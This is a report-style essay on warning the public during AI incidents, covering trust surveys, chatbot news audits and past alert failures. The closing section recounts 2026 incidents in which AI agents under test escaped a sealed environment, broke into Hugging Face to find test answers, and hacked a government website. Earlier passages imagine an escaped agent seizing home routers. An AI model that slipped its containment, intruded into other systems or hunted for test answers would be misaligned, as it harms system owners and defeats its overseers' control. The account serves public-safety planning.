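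A test also can't show whether people would act, because they don't have to do anything in response. A third of adults in RAND's survey had never heard of Wireless Emergency Alerts. Bean and Grevstad surveyed 1,056 people after the 2021 national test (*Wireless emergency alerts*) and found that many misunderstood what the system is for, especially the national alert, though many of these people still trusted it to work.

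While planning the RAND study, an engineer on the team drew a chart of everything that has to go right for an alert to succeed. Parker recalled that nearly every box concerned equipment and the last was labeled "people". He thought that box needed its own chart, which would look much like the sequence of steps Mileti and Sorensen described.

Parker proposed studying this in real emergencies by recruiting a panel in advance and paying its members to answer questions as soon as one happens. Researchers could then ask on the first evening of an AI incident, rather than days later, who had received the warning and what each person had done next.

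## Surveys of whom people trust and audits of what chatbots tell them

A warning can reach every phone in a city and still fail if people distrust the sender. Pollsters often asked about trust in AI companies and governments in 2025 and 2026, but most of their questions were about who should control AI, which isn't quite the same as whom people would believe in an emergency.

### Whom people trust on AI

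Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 (*Americans and AI 2026*). Only 5 percent had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 8 percent had that much confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI Topline*, 2026).

The national totals changed little after 2024, but the two parties swapped places in their confidence in government (Pew Research Center, 2026). The table shows the percentage of people who had not too much confidence or none. Each party includes people who lean towards it.

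| | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |
| Companies to develop and use AI | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

The presidency changed hands between the two surveys, and many people were probably thinking of the current administration when they answered. If so, Democrats would be more likely than Republicans to doubt a federal official who warned the public about an AI incident today, though that might reverse again after another change of president.

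Which institution people trust more depends on the question. In May 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 US adults for the Washington AI Network, a forum whose gala sponsors include Anthropic and Amazon. Asked whose judgment they would trust more on regulating AI, 34 percent chose their member of Congress, 26 percent chose an AI company's chief executive and 40 percent weren't sure, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). But when Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured whether people trusted institutions to use AI responsibly, AI companies did better than the federal government and news organisations, though more people distrusted than trusted each of the three.

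Independent scientists ranked highest in the May poll, with 54 percent of people trusting them "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, compared with 41 percent for state governments and 36 percent for Congress. But scientists would not be neutral messengers for everyone. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that the parties differ over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind.

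None of these results covers mayors, fire departments or emergency managers, who would send most local alerts. The results for state governments are the closest substitute, but they are a poor one. The Denver focus groups described earlier suggest that people trust local police because they know them, but doubt that police have expertise on unfamiliar dangers.

If an AI company had to warn people about its own system, many would suspect that its first statement left something out. In *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, Lange (2026) reported a September 2026 poll in which 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March whether businesses were doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, 76 percent said no.

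People in other countries often trust their governments more than Americans trust theirs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country surveyed. The average was 54 percent, and Singapore's figure was 81 percent. A separate Pew survey in 25 countries found that a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. If an American company's AI agent caused trouble worldwide, people elsewhere might listen more to their own officials than to American ones.

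Officials can't assume that journalists will make up for a lack of public trust. Across 48 countries and territories, 37 percent of people trust most news most of the time, the lowest level since the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford began measuring it in 2015.

### Whose name is on the alert

When FEMA first tested national phone alerts, on 3 October 2018, the message was headed "Presidential Alert". Some Americans had called for people to switch off their phones in protest. Lopez and Guay (2018), in *New data show how Americans really reacted to nationwide cellphone alert*, randomly assigned 3,000 people online to answer questions about privacy and mandatory alerts either just before or just after the test. Those who answered afterwards were slightly more supportive of the alerts, whichever party they favoured.

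Lopez and Guay then found that even accurate statements about who deserved credit could divide people. They gave another group a short description of the test that credited the Trump administration with running it, credited the Obama administration with creating the system, or mentioned neither. Democrats who read about Trump were 7 percent less supportive of the government's power to send alerts, while Republicans' views didn't change. Republicans who read about Obama were 12 percent less supportive.

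The experiment measured support for the alert system during a test that required no action, so it can't show that a Democrat would ignore a flood warning from a Republican president. But the effect appeared in both parties, which makes it hard to explain as dislike of one president.

In 2021 the FCC changed the label from "Presidential Alert" to "National Alert". In a survey in the days after that year's test, more people thought the new label would signal trustworthy information than thought the old one would, according to The Conversation (2023). The respondents were comparing two labels, not reacting to a danger. An emergency manager quoted in the same article said that people were confused during COVID-19 by the many notifications that didn't say who had sent them. This evidence favours naming an agency in the alert and leaving politicians out of it, whoever later leads the briefings.

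### What people say and what they do

Surveys taken in calm times are a weak guide to behaviour in an emergency. In the May 2026 poll, only 16 percent of Americans trusted AI "a lot" to provide accurate information, yet about a quarter had acted on an AI answer in the previous week without checking it. Many of those answers were probably about small matters, but people still act on sources they don't fully trust when those sources are quick and convenient.

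Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found a similar gap when they compared counties by how often their tornado warnings had been false alarms. A county's false alarm rate predicted how residents responded to warnings, but not how many false alarms they thought they had experienced. A survey of perceptions alone would have missed the effect.

The survey questions also differ from the decisions people face in an incident. Someone may doubt that Congress can regulate AI over the next decade and still boil water when the county tells them to. People also rarely rely on one source, so if they distrust the first, they may only spend longer looking for a second. Officials can't use surveys to estimate how many people will follow an instruction, but they can use them to identify groups likely to be doubtful at first and, before an incident, recruit someone those groups believe.

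### Asking a chatbot

More than a billion people use chatbots, and some will ask one whether a warning is real. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent in 2025, but only 1 percent call AI their main source. Press Gazette (2026) noted that news use was not rising in Britain or the United States.

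Those averages may understate the role of chatbots in an emergency, because people who hear a warning look for more information and check whether it is reliable, and they tend to use chatbots for the same things. Among people who get news from chatbots, 42 percent ask follow-up questions and 33 percent ask whether a source is reliable. Many more people see AI answers without opening a chatbot. In Pew's survey 60 percent of Americans said they read the AI summaries above search results, while 13 percent said they got news from chatbots. Google switches its summaries off for some searches about breaking news and shows news stories instead.

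Only 20 percent of people worldwide trust news from chatbots, compared with 44 percent of those who use them. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 American adults, found that only one in five find it easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

### Audits of accuracy on recent news

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. According to DW (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity without knowing which assistant had written them. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20 percent.

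The headline figure of 45 percent covers all significant problems, not just factual errors. The most common was poor sourcing, which affected 31 percent of answers, and a poorly sourced answer can still be right. The EBU and BBC concluded that assistants were not yet a reliable way to get news. Broadcasters have an interest in that conclusion because they compete with chatbots for audiences, but they also reported progress. ASIS, an association of security professionals, noted that the share of answers about BBC news that had significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent within 2025.

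Newer systems do better when the question is clear. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026, each based on a BBC story published that day in one of six languages. The chatbots answered 88 percent correctly on average, and the best reached 96 percent. Accuracy fell by about 16 points on a sample of questions asked without answer options. In Hindi, accuracy was 79 percent even with the options, partly because the chatbots often relied on English sources that gave different details.

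Accuracy fell much further when a question contained a small false assumption. Four leading chatbots that had scored 88 to 96 percent on ordinary questions scored between 19 and 70 percent on these. People in an emergency will ask many such questions. After a boil-water notice, someone might ask, "Why did the city say the water is poisoned?" A good answer would first point out that the city did not say this.

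Suzgun and colleagues traced more than 70 percent of the errors to searches that turned up nothing useful or a similar story with different facts. When the chatbot found a correct source, it nearly always answered correctly. The test allowed reporters several hours to write an account of the news. In the first half hour of an AI incident, there may be no reliable account for a chatbot to find, even if better models search more skilfully.

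NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, found the same weakness during the breaking news of June 2025, when false claims often appeared before accurate reporting. Eleven chatbots repeated false claims or failed to answer 40 percent of the time. Chatbots had previously avoided some falsehoods by refusing to answer. In August 2024 they declined 31 percent of NewsGuard's questions and repeated falsehoods in 18 percent of cases. A year later they declined none and repeated falsehoods in 35 percent, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28 percent by January 2026. NewsGuard asks about false claims that are already spreading, so its rates don't apply to ordinary questions.

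Chatbots handle older falsehoods better than newer ones. Reporters and NewsGuard researchers asked 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda from the previous several months for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The chatbots did surprisingly well, although some search summaries did worse. Fact-checkers had probably debunked many of these stories before the test.

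Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested chatbots on rumours just before publishing its own corrections. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. In one, Grok identified a clip of a fire in Glasgow as a missile attack on Tel Aviv. Some answers improved once Full Fact had published, but others stayed wrong. Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

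### Chatbots that can't see the alert

Only one of these tests used real emergency alerts. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026), by the software developer Kadharmoideen Fadurudeen, describes a test of a weather assistant in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood. A version without access to official alerts reported that there were none, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

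To find out how common this was, Fadurudeen used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to replay 69 cases in which an alert had been active. Without the alert data, 38 percent of the answers described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, while none did when the data was included. He also tried instructing the model to state that it had no access to live alerts. Only 12 answers included that statement, and 45 percent of the answers were still falsely reassuring, so the instruction did not measurably help.

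Even with alert data, the model given a plain prompt raised some level of alarm 88 percent of the time on 32 quiet days, though nearly always a minor one. The assistant's full instructions eliminated these false alarms.

This is a small study of one model. Fadurudeen built the assistant, judged the answers alone and revised his categories after seeing early results. None of the alerts was of the most extreme kind. But the basic problem doesn't depend on the exact percentage. A model that hasn't been given an alert cannot detect that one exists, and an AI incident provides even fewer clues than a storm does.

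### When the chatbot's owner caused the incident

Suppose a company's agent has escaped and is taking over home routers, and a customer asks the company's chatbot whether to unplug hers. The company decides what instructions the chatbot follows and where it searches. Its lawyers may want the chatbot to say little, and its executives may want it to sound reassuring. The incident might also have compromised the chatbot.

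None of the audits tested whether chatbots protect the companies that own them, but there is evidence that business considerations can affect answers in ways users don't see. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, Grok cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, while GPT-5 almost never cited it and Claude never did. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) attributes such differences partly to whether companies comply with the BBC's limits on copying its content. Complying with those limits is a respectable reason to leave out a source, but users still can't tell that it is missing.

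Researchers could test for bias by asking each chatbot about past incidents at its owner and at a rival, then comparing the answers. They would need to use the versions available to the public. Google and OpenAI both objected that Full Fact had tested their chatbots through a channel for developers, not the consumer products. Google added that its website debunked the same claims when Google retested them. Full Fact pointed out that no independent public body systematically checks chatbots' answers.

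### Official alerts inside chatbots

A chatbot company could avoid some of these problems by connecting its product to official alerts, for example through the IPAWS internet feed. Fadurudeen's results suggest that this would prevent much of the false reassurance chatbots give about dangers that officials have issued an alert for.

Unlike a 360-character message, a chatbot could answer the questions that boil-water notices leave open, such as whether to boil water for brushing teeth, in the user's own language. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs across Text and Audio Modalities for Accessible Disaster Assistance* (2026) notes that sirens, television crawls and phone alerts often fail people with sensory, cognitive or language barriers, and that conversational AI might help them. The company that runs the chatbot could also warn its users in every country at once, which would be useful in an incident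 with no area that officials could mark on a map.

But such a warning needs a working internet connection and reaches only people who open the chatbot. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, and only a quarter use one daily. The model might change an instruction when it summarises the alert. The company could prevent that by displaying the official text unaltered, but it would still have to rely on the model to answer follow-up questions. Users might also struggle to tell a real alert from text the model had written in the same style.

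Poor engineering could cause false alarms. Fadurudeen found that all ten "tsunami" cases in an early version of his data were test messages. His assistant didn't check whether an alert was a test, so it could have presented any of them to a user as a real warning.

There seems to be no clear example yet of a major company carrying government emergency alerts inside a general chatbot. Google came close in 2012, when it added official weather and earthquake warnings to its maps (Robertson, *Google adds emergency alerts to Maps*). It has since put a crisis hotline inside Gemini, according to Quartz's *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot* (2026), but a hotline helps individuals in distress rather than warning the public.

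Some governments have built their own chatbots. *AI4Fire* (2026) notes that fire agencies, including California's, now use them to answer the public. An agency that runs its own chatbot can decide which official information the chatbot uses, but may still depend on an AI company for the underlying model. People would also have to know about the chatbot before an emergency, and many would probably ask the one already on their phone instead.

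## Late, false and conflicting warnings in past emergencies

In American tests, half of the phones that received an alert showed it within two minutes, but officials can take much longer to decide whether to send one. Inquiries into past emergencies are the best record of this delay, because investigators can compare call logs, emails and testimony with the times when people died.

### Valencia, October 2024

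On 29 October 2024, floods killed about 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. Spain's phone alert system, ES-Alert, uses cell broadcast, so regional officials could have reached most phones in the area within minutes. They sent their first alert at 8:11 p.m. By then most of the victims were dead, according to a court report that Safe Communities Portugal's *Spain/Floods* summarised.

Jorge Suárez, the regional government's deputy director of emergencies, has given the fullest account of the delay. He testified to an investigating judge in December 2025 and, the following March, to an inquiry by Spain's lower house, the Congreso de los Diputados (2026).

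| Time (p.m.) | Minutes | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5:15 | 0 | Suárez suggests a mass phone message for two flooded towns, where people are stranded on roofs |
| 5:45 | 30 | He has drafted another, telling people below the Forata dam to go to higher ground |
| 6:14 | 59 | Officials begin typing a milder text, which tells people to stay at home |
| 6:38 | 83 | The control room gets that text by email |
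| 7:07 | 112 | Staff have loaded an alert onto the ES-Alert platform |
| 7:20 | 125 | Officials decide to warn the whole province |
| 7:45 | 150 | The regional minister, Salomé Pradas, gives the go-ahead |
| 8:11 | 176 | The alert goes out |

Only the 29 minutes from 6:38 to 7:07 look like technical work, and even those included a decision. Ara's *The technician who validated the DANA alert* reported his testimony that at 6:57 he got confirmation of the plan to send an alert. Officials spent the other 147 minutes, or 84 percent of the delay, proposing, arguing, waiting and rewording. If Spanish phones received the alert as quickly as American ones do, transmission added about two minutes, roughly 1 percent of the total. The 5:15 proposal covered only two towns, so one could fairly count from 6:38 instead. That gives 93 minutes before sending, and transmission is still only about 2 percent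 of the total.

The head of the fire service feared that Suárez's first draft of the warning would cause a stampede, an example of elite panic. Suárez believed officials cut the advice to go to higher ground because it seemed the most alarming part. Pradas doubted that she had the legal power to confine people to their homes. She and other leaders also wanted the mayors to know first, but no mayor joined the video call that staff set up. Even after the go-ahead, officials softened the text and changed the spelling of Valencian words (Rallo, 2025, *Key Official in Dana Management on Pradas*).

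Suárez told the Congress of Deputies that no technician in Spain would send a mass alert without authorisation from the person in charge of the emergency plan. Members of the inquiry complained that the politicians had said they only did what the technicians advised. This arrangement can leave each group waiting for the other to act.

The committee also spent much of the evening worrying about the dam, which held, while the Poyo ravine overflowed into the suburbs south of the city. At 6:43 the river authority emailed the control room about the flow in the ravine. Ara reported that an employee logged the email without telling his superiors, because he couldn't judge how serious the figures were. Firefighters monitoring the ravine had left at about 2:30 without telling the emergency centre.

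The alert that staff had ready at 7:07 was meant for towns below the dam. If officials had sent it then, it might have missed many of the people who died, so not every minute of delay necessarily caused deaths. Suárez said he couldn't know whether an earlier alert would have saved anyone. The misread email may be the detail most relevant to AI, because a developer could easily notify a government with figures that nobody on duty understands.

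The 8:11 alert told people to avoid travelling. The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, called it markedly late and wrong, since many victims had died at home or in garages (La Marea, *La jueza de la dana*, 2025). She has since concluded that staying put was the wrong advice for people on ground floors (Marco, *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"*, 2026). She also sees clear signs that Pradas and her deputy could have prevented deaths in one district (RTVE, *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"*, 2026). Her findings are part of an investigation and are not a verdict.

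### Texas, July 2025

Before dawn on 4 July 2025, flash floods struck the Texas Hill Country and killed at least 135 people. Kerr County suffered most. The officials who should have decided whether to issue a warning there were asleep or away, so they did not argue over it for hours as Valencia's officials had.

| Time (a.m.) | Minutes | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1:14 | 0 | The National Weather Service sends a flash flood warning to phones and weather radios |
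| about 3:30 | 136 | County dispatchers start to receive calls about flooding |
| 4:03 | 169 | The weather service declares a flash flood emergency and tells people to seek higher ground |
| 4:20 | 186 | The sheriff learns of the flood |
| 4:22 | 188 | A firefighter asks dispatchers to send an alert through CodeRED, the county's sign-up system |
| about 5:00 | 226 | The county sends one |

The later times come from the sheriff's testimony and from dispatch recordings in KSAT's *Flood timeline* (2025). The county's emergency manager was ill in bed, and its top elected official was at a lake house 100 miles away. ProPublica reported that when the emergency manager woke, he sent no IPAWS alert because he thought the dozen or more already issued by the weather service were enough. But the weather service's alerts did not say which places to evacuate, a decision that local officials make.

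At Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the river, 25 campers, two counselors and the camp's co-executive director died. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) found that senior staff could follow the weather online but saw no risk to the cabins. Counselors couldn't have phones there. Under the camp's written plan, they were to stay inside during a flood and await instructions, and nobody used the loudspeakers to tell them to leave. The committees concluded that everyone had ample time to walk to safety before the director began moving campers shortly after 3:00 a.m.

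The first official warning went out more than an hour and a half before the camp began to evacuate. An alert from the county might have added urgency, but someone at the camp still had to turn a general warning into an order to leave particular cabins. A hospital or a bank would face the same task after a general warning about an AI agent.

### How often warnings start late

ProPublica identified at least 15 major US disasters since 2016 in which officials in the hardest-hit communities sent no IPAWS alert, or sent one only when people were already caught in the flood, fire or mudslide. Reviewers have examined the local response in 11 of them, and in nine they blamed poor training or planning. Many officials have little practice sending alerts. *Emergency Alerting* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that by October 2019 fewer than 20 percent of state, territorial and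 local alerting authorities had ever sent a phone alert through IPAWS. FEMA has since improved its training materials. Congress told FEMA in 2019 to make users retrain every year, but that programme had not started by the summer of 2025.

Other officials knew how to send an alert but hesitated or held it back. During the 2017 wildfires in Sonoma County, California, the head of emergency management held back a phone alert because he feared chaos on the roads, CBS News reported. In Yancey County, North Carolina, the emergency manager hesitated before Hurricane Helene because an earlier alert had reached people in a neighbouring county and led to an angry phone call. Near Gatlinburg, Tennessee, officials consulted one another for 15 minutes about an evacuation order during a fire in 2016. During those 15 minutes, power and mobile service failed, and many people could no longer receive the order.

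Journalists and investigators look for places where people died, so these fifteen failures can't show what share of warnings come late. A county that warns early and loses nobody rarely gets an inquiry, and neither does one whose officials hesitate over a danger that then fades. Investigators also know how the emergency ended, so the one email about the ravine stands out to them more than it did to an employee dealing with dozens of messages. Witnesses may be protecting themselves. The times are usually the most reliable part of these accounts, because they often come from recordings or computer files. Suárez, for instance, dated the agreed text from the file's metadata.

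Comparing the same place before and after a reform is more informative. After 2017, Sonoma expanded its emergency office from five employees to 20 and wrote message templates in advance. In the 2020 fire season it sent 59 alerts, and nobody died there in two major fires, although those fires moved more slowly through crowded areas. Valencia's officials have also become faster. Ara's *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment* (2025) reported that in September 2025 they sent an alert shortly after forecasters raised their warning to red, before the storm arrived.

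### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false alert to phones and televisions across the state, warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The agency was running an unannounced exercise, and the employee who sent the alert later said he had believed the attack was real.

| Time (a.m.) | Minutes | Event |
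|---|---|---|
| 8:07 | 0 | The false alert goes out |
| 8:09 | 2 | The governor learns that it is false |
| 8:12 | 5 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops further transmission but tells nobody that it was false |
| 8:20 | 13 | The agency posts a correction on Twitter and Facebook |
| 8:22 | 15 | It has reached all the major broadcasters |
| 8:24 | 17 | The governor shares the correction, after a delay because he didn't know his Twitter password |
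| 8:45 | 38 | A correction goes to phones and broadcasters through the alert system |

The agency knew the truth almost immediately but had never planned how to tell people. The FCC told the Senate Commerce Committee that the agency's checklist had no step for correcting a false alert. Staff had to work out what kind of alert to use, consult FEMA and write the message. The FCC's final report concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the 38-minute wait, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018). Requiring a second person's approval would have been one safeguard, since only one employee thought the attack was real.

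In the survey described earlier, most people looked for more information before they took shelter. Others acted on the alert. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025), members of Congress recalled a father who put his child in a storm drain and workers who fled the Pearl Harbor base. One television station displayed a banner suggesting that the military had confirmed the threat, so people who checked the news could have found false confirmation. Some phones never received the alert.

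Bhavini Murthy and colleagues at the CDC (2019) compared tweets from the 38 minutes before Hawaii's false alert was corrected with tweets from the 38 minutes after. Before the correction, people mostly tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on and asked whether it was real. Afterwards, many wrote that they hadn't known what to do or that they no longer trusted the authorities. Twitter users aren't a representative sample of Hawaii's residents, but it's easy to understand why people didn't know what to do, because the alert told them to shelter but not where or how.

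Hawaii now requires two people to approve an alert and keeps a correction ready to send. The FCC made broadcasters report false alerts within 24 hours of discovering them. In 2019 Congress gave the federal government the main responsibility for missile warnings. Senator Schatz had argued for this because only the Defense Department can know a missile is coming, and he thought whoever knows first should tell everyone else. AI developers may also be the first to know of an incident, so by Schatz's principle they would need at least a very fast way to reach an official who can send an alert.

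### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

Tornado research gives some support to officials' fear that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties with how often earlier warnings in the area had been false. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29 percent more people and injure 14 to 32 percent more where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Trainor and colleagues, in the study described earlier, also found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves.

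JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where tornadoes are common. Neither a county's actual false alarm rate for tornado warnings nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they would take shelter.

Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which matter more than survey answers, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier there. Lim and colleagues relied on what people said about themselves. The Inside Climate News article *What Happens When Emergency Alerts Don't Alert Everyone?* cites research on hurricanes and fires which found that people who thought an evacuation had been unnecessary were less likely to plan to leave next time.

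False alarms probably make people somewhat less likely to heed later warnings, but this seems to depend on repeated false alarms. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, yet many people still take shelter. An official considering a first warning about a rogue AI agent has no history of false alarms to worry about.

### Three Mile Island

At 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve then stuck open, letting cooling water escape, and about half the reactor's core melted. The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, was the first to know that something was wrong, but its operators misread their instruments and did not realise how serious the accident was.

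| Time | Minutes | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00 a.m. | 0 | The accident begins |
| 6:56 a.m. | 176 | The plant declares a site emergency |
| 7:02 a.m. | 182 | It notifies the state's emergency agency |
| 7:24 a.m. | 204 | It declares a general emergency |
| 8:25 a.m. | 265 | A local radio station breaks the story |
| 10:55 a.m. | 415 | The lieutenant governor, relying on the company, says that everything is under control |
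| 4:30 p.m. | 750 | He tells reporters that the company has given out conflicting information |

The worst confusion came two days later, when a helicopter crew measured radiation of 1,200 millirems an hour directly above the plant's vent. Officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, mistook this for a reading outside the plant, partly because a colleague had just calculated the same figure for ground level there. They recommended an evacuation, and a county official said on the radio that one might be coming. At about 10:25 a.m. the governor advised people within ten miles to stay indoors, and two hours later he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave.

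That advice applied to a few thousand people, but according to a survey for the NRC, about 144,000 left, or 39 percent of everyone within 15 miles. Roughly four in five of them gave confusing information as one of their reasons. Little radiation escaped, so most would have been safe at home, but they couldn't have known that from statements that changed every few hours, and leaving was a sensible precaution. Their departure is the best-known example of an evacuation shadow.

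The conflict eased when President Carter sent Harold Denton, a senior NRC engineer, to the site. The White House arranged for Denton to speak about the reactor while the governor spoke about evacuation. This worked partly because Denton understood the plant and had no need to defend the company. A presidential commission later found that neither Metropolitan Edison nor the NRC had specific plans for informing the public during an accident.

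### The rules that followed

In 1980 the NRC adopted new emergency rules for nuclear plants, which sort emergencies into four classes.

| Class | What it means |
|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may have slipped, but nobody expects a release that needs a response outside the plant |
| Alert | Safety has slipped substantially, or may have, and any release should be very small |
| Site area emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will, but dangerous radiation should stay within the site |
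| General emergency | The core is melting or may soon, and dangerous radiation could spread beyond the site |

Each plant agrees in advance with state and local officials on the readings or events that put it in each emergency class, so operators don't have to debate how serious the situation is. For example, losing all mains and backup power for 15 minutes typically means a site area emergency. In a general emergency, the plant must also recommend protective actions to officials, who decide what to tell the public.

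A nuclear plant must declare an emergency within 15 minutes of its instruments showing one, then notify state and local authorities within another 15. Once those authorities decide to alert the public, they must be able to reach nearly everyone within about ten miles in roughly 15 minutes, using sirens or other means. At Three Mile Island, the state heard after 182 minutes. Under the current limits, it should hear within 30 minutes of a clear reading, but deadlines help little while operators misunderstand what their instruments show.

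Plants must also plan for a joint information centre, where the company and the government agencies agree on facts and brief reporters together. American emergency managers now use such centres for all kinds of disasters.

No US nuclear plant has declared a general emergency since 1979, so the whole sequence has never been tested in a real one. The NRC grades plants on how often they classify emergencies and notify officials correctly and on time. It increases oversight of plants that score below 90 percent over two years. Most of the score comes from drills, in which staff expect trouble.

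Smaller emergencies have brought late notifications and conflicting accounts. In 1990 the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia lost power and declared a site area emergency. The power failure also disabled the control room's main line to outside agencies, and some of them were notified late. After a steam leak at the Indian Point nuclear plant in New York in 2000, the owner and the authorities gave differing accounts of whether any radiation had escaped, although the amount in dispute was tiny.

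A joint information centre can stop organisations contradicting one another, but the message they agree on may still be wrong. BP and federal agencies ran one after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010. For weeks, officials said the well was leaking 5,000 barrels of oil a day. Scientists later estimated that the initial rate had been about 60,000. An AI developer that shared a centre with the government might likewise supply most of the facts, so the government would need its own experts to check them.

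During Japan's 2011 Fukushima disaster, warnings reached many residents late and governments gave conflicting advice. A parliamentary commission found that only about a fifth of residents in the plant's host town knew of the accident when the government ordered the first evacuation. Japan then told people within 12 miles to leave, while the United States told its citizens to stay 50 miles away. The two governments had no joint centre, and an AI incident affecting many countries could lead to similarly conflicting advice.

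Pre-agreed classes might be the most useful of these ideas for AI, because they would settle much of the argument that took up the evening in Valencia. They would also be the hardest to copy. Engineers have understood reactor gauges for decades, but an AI developer would need to decide what counts as an equivalent reading, such as a model copying itself to an outside computer, and then be able to detect it.

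### CrowdStrike

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a faulty update to its software, and computers around the world began to crash. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call centres in several US states lost service.

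CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, posted on X at about 09:45 UTC, about 336 minutes after the release, that a defective update was to blame, that Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, and that this was not a cyberattack. The post took longer to appear than the alerts in Valencia and Kerr County, but it was very useful because people had begun to suspect an attack. CrowdStrike could be definite because it knew exactly what it had sent and when. A developer whose AI agent was behaving strangely might not be able to rule out an intruder on the first morning.

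The post was less helpful about what to do. Kurtz said the company had deployed a fix, which was true, but the fix did little for computers that couldn't start. Technicians often had to visit each machine, restart it in a special mode and delete a file. The post referred customers to a support portal for details and contained no apology, although Kurtz apologised on television soon afterwards. CrowdStrike published a preliminary account of the error five days after the post and a fuller one in August.

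CrowdStrike's customers were organisations, so it had no direct way to tell a stranded traveller or a patient what to do. Airlines and hospitals had to do that, sometimes while their own computers were down. Criminals took advantage of the search for a repair by registering websites resembling CrowdStrike's and circulating a fake "hotfix" that installed malicious software. CISA warned about such scams the same day and told people to follow instructions only from legitimate sources.

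## How the public learned of the AI incidents of 2026

CrowdStrike's chief executive named the cause of the company's outage within six hours, but in July 2026 the public waited ten days to learn whose AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June, and Australians learned of it 97 days later.

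### Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

| Date | Days | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | 0 | The break-in begins, and it continues until 13 July |
| 16 July | 5 | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing whose agent it was |
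| 19 July | 8 | OpenAI's monitoring software raises an alert about its own systems |
| 20 July | 9 | OpenAI connects the two incidents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | 10 | OpenAI tells the public |
| 28 July | 17 | OpenAI adds more details |
| 26 August | 46 | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

For five days the public had only the account of the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was a good first statement. The company said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, that it had found no tampering with public models, and that it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It admitted it didn't know which model had powered the agent. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, the keys that programs use to log in, and to review recent activity on their accounts. That advice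 was just as sound after everyone learned who was responsible.

Hugging Face did not say when it would give its next update, and one reader asked in the comments whether there was a feed for future notices. The breach came from a company's own test, not from an attacker in the usual sense, but Hugging Face wondered whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safety rules bypassed or an open model that had none. The public still had no reason to suspect a test when Axios published *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) on 20 July.

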